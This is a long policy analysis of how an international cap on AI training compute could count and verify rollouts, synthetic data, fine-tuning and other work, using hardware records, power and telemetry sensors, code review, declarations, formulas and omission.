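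More rollouts may bring weaker returns as tasks get longer. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* considers a task that takes a model more than a million tokens and ends in a pass or fail. The result gives the training algorithm at most one bit, so reinforcement learning yields roughly a millionth as much information per FLOP as pre-training. Millidge replies, in the same summary, that most of the information in ordinary text doesn't help a model learn to reason, while the single bit shows whether its reasoning worked. The success of reasoning training on shorter tasks supports Millidge. The inefficiency could still be a serious limit on tasks that take days, although a narrow cap would let a rich developer overcome it by buying more chips.

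*Larger teachers* are of limited use because even a narrow cap restricts the training of new ones. A teacher also helps less once the student catches up with it. Pistillo and Villalobos cite work on reinforcement-learning agents in which reusing an earlier agent cut the compute needed to match it by a factor of 10 to 15, but cut the compute needed to surpass it by a factor of only two to five.

More inference can replace training, within limits. Pistillo and Villalobos report that generating ten times as many samples on one mathematics benchmark helped about as much as training with five times the compute. They doubt that many developers would use this to avoid a threshold, because it makes every customer request more expensive. This objection is weaker if the developer trains on the results, because it then runs the long search once and gets a model that needs less searching next time. AlphaGo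 Zero improved this way.

Inference is also becoming more productive. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's o4-mini took about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to score about 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and GPT-5.2 took about 5 million that December. The two models may use different amounts of compute per token, so the reduction in FLOP is uncertain. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, finds that some recent models keep improving when they use far more compute on a task than they used on any task in training. A developer could use such a model to solve problems it normally couldn't and train the next model on the solutions, though nobody has published how many times this can be repeated before the gains run out.

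### Evidence that would settle the question

Audited breakdowns from several frontier developers would settle how much compute a narrow definition leaves out. Each would have to cover a whole project and give both FLOP and chip-hours for every entry, including the discarded runs and data generation that published tables omit. Wilhelm and Kao already ask researchers to report rollouts, updates and reward models separately. Dean and Larsen's proposed disclosures would nearly provide such a breakdown if companies divided capability work by entry. Denain and Wu hope for more figures when OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX go public, but stock-market filings list spending and rarely show how the chips were used.

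Researchers would need experiments to estimate how far developers would move work outside a narrow definition after a cap, since audits can't show this. They could hold the compute for parameter updates fixed, increase the compute for generating and selecting data tenfold and then a hundredfold, and compare the resulting models with others that had more training. If a hundredfold increase in data generation were worth only 20 per cent more training compute, states could leave data generation out of the definition and set the cap slightly lower. If it were worth ten times the training compute, a narrow cap of 10²⁵ would permit models as capable as those negotiators had expected at 10²⁶. The researchers would have to run the experiments on subjects both with and without checkable answers, since the results will probably differ, and repeat them as methods improve.

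## What inspectors can learn from hardware records and site visits

The case for a narrow definition depends on inspectors being able to confirm the activities it includes, and the main objection to a broad one is that they cannot confirm the activities it adds. Experiments from 2026 partly test both assumptions. At a known site, inspectors can calculate an upper limit on total compute and can usually tell ordinary training from ordinary inference. To count rollouts or synthetic data, they must also know why a model was generating text, which will be much harder to establish.

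Most of the evidence is available only inside the site. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts continuously, but the size of the load does not distinguish such a site from other large electricity users. The heavy traffic of a training run stays on the internal network, so an outside observer could at most detect occasional transfers, such as dataset downloads.

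### A ceiling from chips and running time

Inspectors can calculate a ceiling on training compute from the number of chips, their peak speed and their running time, without judging what the chips were doing. The ceiling holds because no chip can exceed its peak speed. At 16-bit precision, 320 H100s running at full speed for a year would perform just under 10²⁵ FLOP, so a site of that size could not break a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP within a year. H100s run twice as fast at 8-bit precision, so the number of chips falls to 160. For a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the numbers are 32 chips at 16-bit precision and 16 at 8-bit.

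At larger sites, the upper limit that inspectors can calculate from hardware records is too high to be much use. Running at peak speed for a year, 10,000 H100s could perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 30 times a cap of 10²⁵. In practice, chips run well below peak speed and many serve customers rather than train models, but inspectors often have to rely on what the developer tells them about both. Erben and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could supply some of this information about their customers, since they already collect it for billing and performance monitoring. Even detailed data on traffic within and between chips would give only an upper bound on a customer's training compute. A more precise figure would require combining several kinds of measurement.

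Dividing the total among entries is also difficult, because current tools cannot measure each job's utilisation separately when two jobs share a chip. The records are unwieldy too, because at a site with 100,000 chips some hardware fails about every half hour. Erben and colleagues would therefore let developers report averages for a whole run instead of a log for every chip. That is sensible for EU notification, but inspectors from a rival state would probably want the individual logs so that they could check randomly chosen chip-hours.

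### When two estimates agree

Inspectors can get closer to the true figure by comparing a hardware-based estimate with an architecture-based one. Erben and colleagues found an average gap of 1.4 times across 23 models, with a standard deviation of 0.68. If each gap is the larger estimate divided by the smaller, a spread that wide means at least one pair differed by more than a factor of two. Even the average gap could put one estimate at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the other at 1.1 × 10²⁵, on opposite sides of a 10²⁵ cap.

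The developers of those 23 models published their figures voluntarily and had no cap to stay under. Agreement between the two estimates would be weaker evidence under a cap, because the developer supplies the inputs to both formulas. If a developer understates its chip-hours and its training tokens in the same proportion, the estimates will agree and both will be too low. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. That threshold would catch gross errors, but a developer could exceed a cap several times over without producing such a gap.

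The comparison is more useful when some of the data comes from someone other than the developer. Inspectors can count the chips themselves, and a cloud company can report the hours it sold. Erben and colleagues draw here on a 2024 proposal to use cloud companies as record keepers and verifiers for AI regulation. Cloud companies' reports help less when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group, or when a developer rents from several companies and each knows only its own part. About 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, so even the EU would depend on other governments for much of this information.

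Inspectors could also test a released model and use scaling laws to estimate its training compute from its performance, without seeing any secrets. A model that performed far better than its declared compute suggested could justify an investigation. But better algorithms, distillation or reinforcement learning could also explain the result, so inspectors could not use the estimate in the count.

### What electricity use adds

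Every operation uses energy, but electricity records alone can't show how many operations were performed, mainly because some use far more energy than others. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much undeclared computation would remain possible even with a perfect power meter. On an Nvidia A100, the paper reports measurements between 0.8 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, depending mostly on numerical precision. The same energy reading could therefore come from a few high-energy operations or many low-energy ones.

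Suppose a developer declares D operations. The largest number of undeclared operations, X, that the energy reading allows is:

X = (D · (r₁ − r₀) + E) ÷ r

Here r₁ and r₀ are the highest and lowest plausible energy per declared operation, E is the uncertainty about energy used for anything other than computing, and r is the lowest possible energy per undeclared operation. Undeclared work must also fit into the time that declared work leaves free, so the lower of the energy and time limits applies. Kimpson and colleagues calculated the worst case under increasingly favourable conditions.

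| What inspectors know or assume | Undeclared compute they cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| The energy used and the declared number format | 116% of the chip's capacity |
| Also the energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it | 34% |
| Also that undeclared work resembles one of two tested language-model workloads | 7.1% |
| Also that the chip was active throughout | 5.9% |

The highest figure exceeds 100 per cent because undeclared work might use a faster number format than the declared work. These figures are theoretical limits, but tests on a real chip showed that at least 41 per cent was physically possible. Re-running the declared work lowers the figure only if inspectors know the chip's clock speed, and no method now in use lets them establish it independently. Without the clock speed, the figure stays near 100 per cent.

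The two lowest figures also depend on assumptions that inspectors may be unable to check. Even 5.9 per cent would be a lot at a large site. If that figure applied to 10,000 H100s, they could perform 10²⁴ undeclared FLOP in about 20 days. Inspectors can use electricity records to find a large inconsistency, but not to confirm a count.

### Telling training from inference

The ceiling is more useful if inspectors can separate the chips used for training from the rest. For 10,000 H100s over 20 days, the ceiling is about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If inspectors can establish that only 4,000 of those chips were used for training, the ceiling on training compute falls to 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below a cap of 10²⁵.

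Training leaves several physical signs besides the extra computation of the backward pass. Memory speed limits the parameter update, so the chip briefly draws less power during that step. When many chips train together, they alternate between computing and exchanging gradients, often about once a second, and the group's total power draw rises and falls with each cycle. Chips that only run models for customers show none of these signs.

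In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) looked for signs of training in telemetry, the readings that chips already record. They collected nine measurements every second, including power, temperature and memory use, and trained a classifier on 1,404 runs across nine types of Nvidia chip. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead clamped a sensor around the power cables of a single H200. They made five-second recordings at ten million readings a second, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work.

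*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a similar sensor but trained the detector only on work that the operator had declared. The detector flags anything that does not match that work, so inspectors can build it without examples of hidden training.

A power meter for a whole site would be much easier to install than a sensor on every chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used simulated data to test whether such a meter could detect training. They looked for the regular rhythm of training in the power signal, using a method from sonar that can follow a frequency as it drifts.

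| Evidence | Tested on | Main result | Hardest disguised cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in telemetry (Rahman and Tajdari) | Nine types of chip, up to eight chips together | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detected |
| Current in the power cables (Gargiulo and Kulp) | One H200 | 97% accuracy on models new to the classifier | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an added test |
| Current compared with declared work (Kimpson) | One H200 and one small model | At least 99.9% of training periods flagged | The same, but without the kind that was hardest in the two studies above |
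| Power supply of a whole site (Kimpson and colleagues) | Simulated data | At least 96% detected within five minutes | At least 87% detected within a day |

These are strong results for such a young field. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, disguising training slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent. In small-scale training runs by Kimpson and colleagues, the disguises that worked best against a site meter required 93 to 267 per cent more compute to reach the same result. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6 per cent of disguised training spread over several chips, which matters more for a cap than training on one chip. The most difficult cases in both chip-level studies involved training a small set of added parameters while leaving the rest of the model fixed. Inspectors should therefore expect some fine-tuning to be harder to detect than pre-training.

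A classifier that is accurate on individual readings can still raise many false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the periods in which a chip was not training. At a site where 10,000 chips only served customers, that rate would wrongly flag about 300 of them at any moment. Inspectors could reduce the number by combining readings over time and across chips, but nobody has published a test of this at a large site. Kimpson's detector raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was serving for only half an hour of that time and idle for the rest. With so little serving time, Kimpson could not rule out a rate of about six false alarms an hour on a single chip.

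An alarm also means different things in different systems. Kimpson's detector identifies work that the operator did not declare, and it raised the alarm almost continuously during undeclared non-AI work. It depends on a complete recording of the declared work, and inspectors would have to supervise that recording. If the recording is incomplete or false, the detector can miss undeclared work without any sign of trouble, so Kimpson recommends testing it regularly with known training.

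The site meter detects a regular rhythm in power use, but other work can also produce one. According to Kimpson and colleagues, large batches of inference may resemble training for this reason. The meter would also need to take at least two readings a second, far more than a billing meter takes. It cannot measure the size of a run, so a state that allowed some training at the site would still need chip-hours or code to calculate the run's FLOP.

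### Tests of slower connections

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested a limit on data traffic between machines in July 2026, using two machines with two A100s each. Training language models produced average traffic of 1 to 3 gigabytes per second between the machines, while generating text produced about 10 kilobytes per second. They concluded that a limit of 1 megabyte per second would allow inference but stop training from finishing in a reasonable time. The limit also made a published training method detectable, even though the method was designed to reduce this traffic.

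The margin was smaller for other uses. Generating images at one request every two seconds produced peaks of about 700 kilobytes per second, not far below the limit, and a busy commercial service could need more. Loading a model onto the machines also briefly exceeded the limit, so inspectors would have to allow exceptions. The prototype ran as software on the developer's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe it as trivially easy to falsify. An enforceable version would need equipment that the developer could not alter.

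A bandwidth limit might slow some reinforcement learning, though it is unclear whether it would stop it. The chips that generate rollouts need updated copies of the model's parameters during training. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters is 200 gigabytes, so sending one copy at 1 megabyte per second would take about 2.3 days. A finished model that only generates training data does not need these updates.

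### Why generated training data looks like customer service

Generating rollouts, producing synthetic data and answering customers all use the same forward passes, so the most reliable signs of training are absent. The experiments above were not designed to tell these uses apart. Rahman and Tajdari sort their 867 training runs into supervised, distributed, partial and disguised training, with no separate category for reinforcement learning. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded several forms of fine-tuning. The accuracy figures from these experiments therefore do not measure how well inspectors could separate rollouts from customer requests.

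A developer generating training data has no customers waiting, so it can send requests in large, steady batches, whereas customer demand usually rises and falls through the day. But companies also buy inference in bulk to process documents or test software. Inspectors could use an unusual pattern to choose which machines to examine, but they would have to trace the generated text to learn its purpose.

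### Re-running work and reviewing code

To check inference, inspectors could record what goes into and comes out of each group of chips. Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe how a *network tap*, a device that copies the traffic on a cable, could log each request and the model's answer. Inspectors would then rerun a random sample of requests with the declared model on separate chips and compare the answers. If one request in 100 was false, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. If one in 1,000 was false, the chance would be 26 per cent.

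Inspectors can check training in the same way. The developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals, and inspectors pick one interval at random. They load the earlier copy, run the declared code on the declared data, and compare the result with the later copy, allowing for small rounding differences between chips. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP with 1,000 saved intervals, one check would take about 10²² FLOP, or 18 days on 16 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation.

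Inspectors can confirm which model wrote a piece of text by re-running the model, and can then calculate the compute from the text's length. To find out whether the text became training data, they would have to compare the log with the training set. They could store a short digital fingerprint of every answer and check samples of the training data against these. A full log would also include answers that the developer discarded and left out of the finished dataset. But simple fingerprints match only text that reaches the training set unchanged, and the log has to cover every machine that might have written the text.

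Code gives better evidence for rollouts within a declared training run. It shows how many attempts the model makes at each task, which model scores them and when the updates follow. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters makes 16 attempts at each of a million tasks, and an average attempt is 10,000 tokens long. Generating each token takes 2 · P operations, where P is the number of parameters, so the rollouts take about 3.2 × 10²² FLOP. Inspectors could re-run a few tasks to check the average length. They can therefore count these rollouts with reasonable confidence, though they could not have recognised them from power readings alone.

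These inspection methods expose valuable secrets. Re-running inference requires the model's parameters and the customers' requests, and reviewing a training run reveals the code, the data and the methods for choosing between attempts. Built-in telemetry reveals much less, because it contains no text or parameters. Fast sensors on power cables can also expose secrets, since Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work that recovered details of a model's design from physical emissions. A state that allowed only slow power readings and traffic totals would protect more secrets, but inspectors could not learn what a developer had done with generated text.

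### Data from other companies and countries

Hardware records at a developer's own site don't cover the compute used to produce synthetic data that the developer buys or generates through another company's paid service. A contract and a payment can show that the purchase took place and roughly how much data it covered, but inspectors need the seller's records to determine how much compute was used.

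Inspectors can tell little from a dataset about how much compute was used to generate it. A model with 100 billion parameters would need about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to generate a training set of 17 trillion tokens, more than three times the training limit in the MIRI draft. At two bytes per token, that training set would take up about 34 terabytes, which would fit on a few hard drives. Inspectors who watched only the connections into a data centre would see a modest transfer.

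If the seller is in another state that has joined the agreement, inspectors there could examine its logs and re-run a sample. The two inspection teams would have to share commercial information, which both companies may resist. If the seller's country is outside the agreement, the buyer's declaration may be the only evidence. The same applies to a developer's own foreign subsidiary, where auditors may also have no payment between independent companies to check.

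### What inspectors can confirm for each entry

The table covers cases where inspectors know about the site, have access to its chips and records, and can review the code and data of declared runs.

| Entry | Best evidence | What it can establish | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Chip-hours, workload classification, code, data and re-run intervals | That the run took place, and its approximate compute | The compute used to produce the data |
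| Fine-tuning | Code, data and saved copies of the model | The compute of a declared run | That there were no other short runs |
| Reinforcement-learning updates | Training code and re-run intervals | The compute of the declared updates | That there were no other short runs |
| Rollouts | Training code and re-run tasks | The number of attempts and their approximate compute within a declared run | Whether text generated elsewhere also served as rollouts |
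| Synthetic data made on site | Logs of generated text, compared with the training data | Which model wrote the matching text, and the compute that took | The origin of edited text, or samples missing from the logs |
| Running a teacher or reward model | Training code and re-run samples | The compute used within a declared run | Earlier use outside that run |
| Training a teacher or reward model | Records of its own training run | Its total, if inspectors monitored that run | The total for a model trained earlier or elsewhere |
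| Experiments and abandoned runs | Chip-hours and workload classification | That training took place, especially in large runs | Which later model benefited |
| Use after release | Customer records and re-run requests | That the requests were genuine, and their compute | Whether the developer will later train on the answers |
| Data bought from another developer | Contracts, payments and the seller's logs | The purchase and, with the seller's help, the compute | The compute, if the seller has no records or refuses access |
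| Data generated abroad | Inspection of the foreign site | As much as for data made on site, if inspectors have equal access | Almost everything, if the country is outside the agreement |

Inspectors can count rollouts well if they are part of a declared run, but badly if the developer generated them separately. Whether inspectors can confirm a computation therefore depends on more than whether it changes parameters or generates text. A rule that counted only what inspectors can confirm would have to specify the circumstances as well as the kind of computation.

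### What works now and what needs new equipment

States could begin with ordinary inspection methods. Inspectors can count chips, read electricity meters, examine invoices and cloud bills, interview staff, and compare two estimates of a declared run's compute. They can also review code and data and re-run samples if the developer cooperates and both sides accept the chips used. These methods work best for large declared runs and depend heavily on access.

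Built-in telemetry is partly ready. Nvidia chips have provided these readings for several generations without slowing the work, but the operator controls the software that reports them. Rahman and Tajdari say that a reliable system would need a protected way to read the counters, signed messages to the inspector, and proof that nobody had replaced the monitoring software. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) explore measurements that might work even when inspectors trust neither the chip nor the computer that controls it. These measurements can indicate that a chip is busy, but they fall short of identifying an entry.

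With external sensors, inspectors would not need to trust the operator's software, but they would have to install the sensors, protect them from tampering and test them on large groups of chips. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure real training on many chips with an external meter but do not yet have the equipment. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that other groups have built prototypes of network taps and of hardware that limits traffic. Erben and colleagues also discuss chips that would keep secure logs of their own activity for inspectors to read, but judged in 2025 that the technology for a complete system of this kind did not yet exist.

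Open data could speed up some of this work. Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson have published their recordings, and Rahman and Tajdari have published the code for their workloads, so researchers in rival states can test the same methods. None of these collections includes a training run on thousands of chips. Publicly funded computing centres could fill that gap by publishing labelled readings from their own runs, ideally marking reinforcement learning and data generation separately.

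Researchers are also working on ways to check computation without seeing all of it. More than 100 researchers and engineers met in May 2026 to discuss such methods, according to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). The topics included hardware that protects data while processing it, and zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove a statement about a computation without revealing its contents. Either method might eventually let inspectors re-run or check work with less risk to commercial secrets.

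A commenter in the online discussion of *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* suggests verifying inference first and relying on audits of finished models until training verification is ready. Inference logs would help with rollouts and synthetic data, which are the hardest entries to confirm from hardware signals. But an audit of a finished model can reveal its capabilities without establishing how much compute went into it. If a cap began before training verification was ready, inspectors would still need chip counts, declared records and code review to calculate total compute.

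## Whether to declare, estimate or leave out what cannot be verified

Chip counts, declared records and code review will leave some computation unconfirmed, and states have to decide what number to enter for it. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after about five years of serious effort. David (in Somerville), writing as a non-expert in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026), says a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down. States that want to keep their chips running in the meantime need to declare, estimate by formula or leave out whatever inspectors cannot confirm. They may always need to do this for some entries, such as a teacher model whose developer kept no records.

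None of the proposals for a cap directly compares these three treatments, so the comparison has to rest largely on inference from how each would work. Most of the worked figures are illustrations.

### Declaration

Under declaration, the developer reports a figure for each entry that inspectors cannot confirm, and the figure is counted as reported. Some developers already report part of this voluntarily. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, includes a snapshot of how the company allocates compute. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessors.

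The main argument for declaration is that it makes concealment a breach that somebody can expose. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider whistleblower programmes ready to use, but call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. As a rough illustration, if 20 people know that a figure is false and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰). With four people, it falls to 19 per cent. It is 18 per cent if 20 people know but each has only a 1 per cent chance of reporting it because their government punishes informants. Understating data generation may take only a few people, since the chips do the same work however it is logged.

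A false figure also has to fit the other records. Baker and colleagues describe a check in which sensors such as power meters give an expected total for a site, and the declared uses have to add up to it. If a developer leaves 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of data generation out of its declaration, it must attribute those chip-hours to another use, such as customer inference, and show that those customers exist. A declared entry is therefore harder to falsify when the developer must also declare everything else at the site. Inspectors have no such total when the developer buys its data from a country outside the agreement.

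Dean and Larsen expect a duty to declare would also lead chief executives and boards to check their own staff's figures more carefully, since a false disclosure could make them liable. They would put disclosures first in the safety framework that companies publish under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and later in financial filings or regulation with stronger penalties. They also warn that figures can drift without any explicit deception, as people choose the labels that look best, so they want companies to state outright that they are not doing capability work on outside chips or labelling it as something else.

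The main problem with requiring developers to declare compute that cannot be verified is that honest developers lose allowance and pay for record-keeping, while a developer who falsely declares none avoids both. A rival state may learn through intelligence that the declaration is false but may be unable to prove the breach without revealing its source.

States could reduce this problem by enforcing record-keeping as well as accurate reporting. Baker and colleagues point out that under nuclear non-proliferation rules, inspectors can presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, and that an agreement can make the refusal itself a breach. If developers had to keep logs of all generated text, a missing month of logs would be a breach even if nobody could show what the chips had been doing. A complete set of forged logs would still pass, though forging one takes more people and more work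 than changing a reported total.

### Certifying that the rest is small

Erben and colleagues propose a lighter declaration for the EU threshold. A developer would report its main training techniques individually and certify that all the others together took less than 20 per cent of total training compute, without giving a figure for each. It would keep detailed records in case the regulator wanted them, and the regulator could require a full count of any technique that seemed risky.

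The 20 per cent figure comes from measurement error. Erben and colleagues propose that the regulator take the geometric mean of the hardware-based and architecture-based estimates, which is the square root of their product. The two estimates differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, so the geometric mean differs from each by a factor of √1.4, or about 1.18. They round this up to 20 per cent, reasoning that a regulator need not track an amount smaller than the uncertainty in the total. They add that even mistaking 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for 4 × 10²⁵ would matter little when thresholds are a factor of ten apart.

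This reasoning suits a notification threshold better than a cap. Leaving work out always lowers the count, and measurement error, which can go either way, may lower it further. If a developer reports 10²⁵ FLOP, but its estimate is too low by a factor of 1.18 and it has left out the full 20 per cent, the true total is (1.18 ÷ 0.8) × 10²⁵, or about 1.48 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Inspectors would also struggle to check the certificate, because they would have to measure the work it exempts. By Epoch AI's figures, data generation was about 20 per cent of the combined compute for generating phi-4's data and pre-training the model, so a slightly lower estimate would have let Microsoft use a certificate to leave data generation out.

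A cap could keep the certificate's simplicity by counting the whole exemption as used. If a developer chose not to itemise its smaller techniques, its measured compute would be divided by 0.8, so 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP would count as 10²⁵. A developer whose untracked work was much smaller than the exemption could itemise it and have only that amount added. Erben and colleagues do not propose this rule, which would turn their declaration into a formula.

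### Formula

A formula replaces the unknown figure with one that inspectors can calculate. In general terms:

C = M + Σ k · z

Here C is the total that states compare with the cap, M is the compute that inspectors have measured, z is an observable quantity that tends to rise with an unmeasured activity, and k is the number of FLOP that states agree to count for each unit of z. Σ means that inspectors add up k · z for every entry they treat this way.

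No proposal for a cap defines its count in this form, but several use parts of it. Aguirre calls for good approximations of total compute alongside an exact method. Pistillo and Villalobos propose dividing the threshold by ten for models made by reuse, which has the same effect as multiplying those models' count by ten. Erben and colleagues would use the peak speed of the smallest number format when jobs in different formats share a chip, though they acknowledge that this may overstate the compute. The New START arms control treaty of 2010 is a precedent, since it counted each deployed heavy bomber as one warhead however many it could carry.

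Estimating compute by applying a multiplier to an observable quantity is attractive to rival states because inspectors don't need the true figure. They don't ask how many samples a developer discarded, so the developer cannot gain by lying about it. Both sides also use the same multiplier, so neither has to trust the other's estimate. These advantages depend on choosing a quantity that the developer cannot easily change without also changing the activity behind it.

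**Retained synthetic tokens.** Inspectors with access to a training set could count the model-written tokens in it and charge for the discarded ones by assumption. If the generating model has P parameters and states assume that developers keep a fraction a of what they generate, the multiplier is:

k = 2 · P ÷ a

Generating 2 trillion retained tokens with a 100-billion-parameter model takes 4 × 10²³ FLOP, excluding the tokens that were discarded. With an assumed acceptance rate of one in ten, 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP would count toward the cap.

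| Share of tokens the developer really kept | Real compute | Charge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 8 × 10²³ | 4 × 10²⁴ | Five times too high |
| 1 in 10 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²⁴ | Correct |
| 1 in 100 | 4 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁴ | Ten times too low |

Erben and colleagues make essentially this objection to any standard compute figure per sample. They conclude that the number of samples has no consistent relation to the compute used to obtain them, because rejection rates vary.

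A multiplier that is too low makes the total wrong and gives developers a reason to do more of the undercounted work. The formula above does not count discarded tokens beyond the assumed nine per retained token. A developer could halve its retained set to a trillion tokens, select them far more strictly, and see its counted compute fall to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP while its real compute rose. If the multiplier is too high, a developer that keeps most of what it generates loses allowance to work it never did, and may switch to a less efficient method with a lower counted total.

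Inspectors would also have to know which tokens a model generated, and they often can't tell from the text. States could presume that text is synthetic unless the developer shows that a person wrote it or that it predates the wide use of language models. That would give developers a reason to document where their data came from, but it would be harsh on anyone training on recent web pages.

**Unexplained chip-hours**, those a developer cannot account for, are a better observable. Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting that uses these hours only to test whether a violation was possible. A formula would go further by presuming that the hours were spent on training and adding them to the count until the developer showed otherwise.

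At 40 per cent utilisation and 16-bit precision, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour. A site with 10,000 of them has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. Suppose the cap is 10²⁵ FLOP and inspectors have measured 6 × 10²⁴ in a declared run there. If 5 per cent of the site's chip-hours remain unexplained and are presumed to have gone to the run, they add about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the developer stays under the cap at 7.5 × 10²⁴. If 20 per cent remain unexplained, they add about 6.2 × 10²⁴, and the developer exceeds the cap at about 1.2 × 10²⁵.

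The presumption moves the burden of proof to the developer. Harack and colleagues list the asymmetric burden of verifying negative claims among the main challenges for AI agreements, since it is hard to show that something did not happen. The developer knows what its chips were doing and can often prove it with less effort than inspectors would need to disprove it. The presumption also covers rollouts, synthetic data and small experiments without anyone having to tell them apart.

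States still have to choose a value for the multiplier. If the hidden work ran at 60 per cent utilisation with 8-bit numbers, the charge above would be a third of the true figure. States could prevent this undercount by charging every unexplained hour at the chip's 8-bit peak, but then leaving 5 per cent of the hours unexplained would add 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and put the developer over the cap. Westover and Sheffield prefer overcounting, which would support a high multiplier, but their rule is for slowing a company down. Under a cap, overcounting could cause a lawful training run to be treated as illegal.

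A strict presumption could catch a lot of compute that was used harmlessly or not at all. In Dean and Larsen's hypothetical company, 7 per cent of compute is idle. At the site above, counting that share at the 40 per cent rate would add about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, even though the chips did nothing. Power meters could cheaply confirm that the chips were idle for most of those hours. It would be harder to clear work done for customers who forbid the company to keep transcripts, or for hospitals and defence ministries with good reasons for secrecy.

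States would also have to decide which model to count unexplained hours towards, and for how long. If a developer trains two models, the hours cannot all have gone into both, but inspectors may be unable to tell how they were divided. A strict rule would add them all to the larger run. The hours would have to stop counting eventually, because a site that leaves 5 per cent of its hours unexplained would accumulate 10²⁵ FLOP in about 20 months even if it declared no runs. But a developer could use those hours to generate training data and save it until they no longer count.

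### Letting developers replace the formula with evidence

When the formula overcounts a developer's compute, the usual remedy is to let the developer submit its records and use the measured figure instead. This helps careful developers, but those who still use the formula will then tend to be the ones it undercounts. Suppose the multiplier assumes that developers keep one token in ten. A developer that keeps one in two will submit its records, because doing so cuts its count fivefold. One that keeps one in 50 will stay with the formula, which gives it a fifth of the correct count. Insurers face the same problem when their low-risk customers leave.

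States should therefore set the multiplier near the highest plausible value rather than at the average, and make it easy to replace with a verified figure. A developer can then keep its allowance by disclosing the evidence for that figure, but loses some of its allowed FLOP if it prefers secrecy.

Disclosure may be the larger problem, since generation logs can reveal how a developer chooses data. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre, verified by both sides, that can run computations without exposing the inputs. If someone built one, a developer could submit its logs there and release only the total.

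New hardware might eventually make some multipliers unnecessary. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a processor that would accompany each chip and record, in a verifiable receipt, how much computation went into every intermediate result, such as a model's output or a gradient. An inspector could trace the receipts back to the random numbers from which training began and add them up, provided the tracking was detailed enough to avoid counting the same operations twice. The receipts could also carry fingerprints of the training data, which would connect generated text to the model later trained on it. A treaty could have each entry's multiplier expire when such equipment becomes available.

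### Omission

The simplest treatment is to leave the entry out and lower the cap. If states want total compute to stay below L, and every developer puts a share s of its compute into the omitted entry, they can set the cap on counted compute at:

L′ = (1 − s) · L

If the intended limit on total training compute is 10²⁵ FLOP and the omitted entries account for 20 per cent of that total, the cap on the remaining entries is 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The omitted entries are not reported, so they cannot be misreported, and inspectors need no access to them.

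Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that including fine-tuning would barely change the total, because it took little compute compared with pre-training. They also argued that the exact method of measurement mattered little while pre-training compute was growing about fourfold a year. They noted one exception, a small robotics model called Swift, whose fine-tuning took about twice as much compute as its pre-training. A rule that left out fine-tuning would have counted only about a third of Swift's total.

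Exceptions like Swift show when a lower cap stops working. The formula for L′ uses a single value of s for all developers, but one developer might put 10 per cent of its compute into the omitted entry and another might put in 60 per cent.

| Cap on counted compute | Total for the 10% developer | Total for the 60% developer |
|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 2.25 × 10²⁵ |
| 4 × 10²⁴ | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ |

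If states leave an entry out of the count, they can either let a developer that uses it heavily exceed the intended total more than twofold or hold a developer that uses it lightly to less than half of that total. The omitted share will also change, because developers will move work into the entry once it no longer counts toward the cap. Lowering the cap then cannot limit total compute, although it may still limit how much a developer can gain from that compute.

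If states adjust for capability instead of compute, the range is wider. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training techniques can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. States would have to lower the cap to 5 × 10²³ FLOP to hold a developer at the top of that range to the equivalent of 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer at the bottom would then reach the equivalent of only 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting the compute used for post-training would not solve this either, because some of the techniques use very little.

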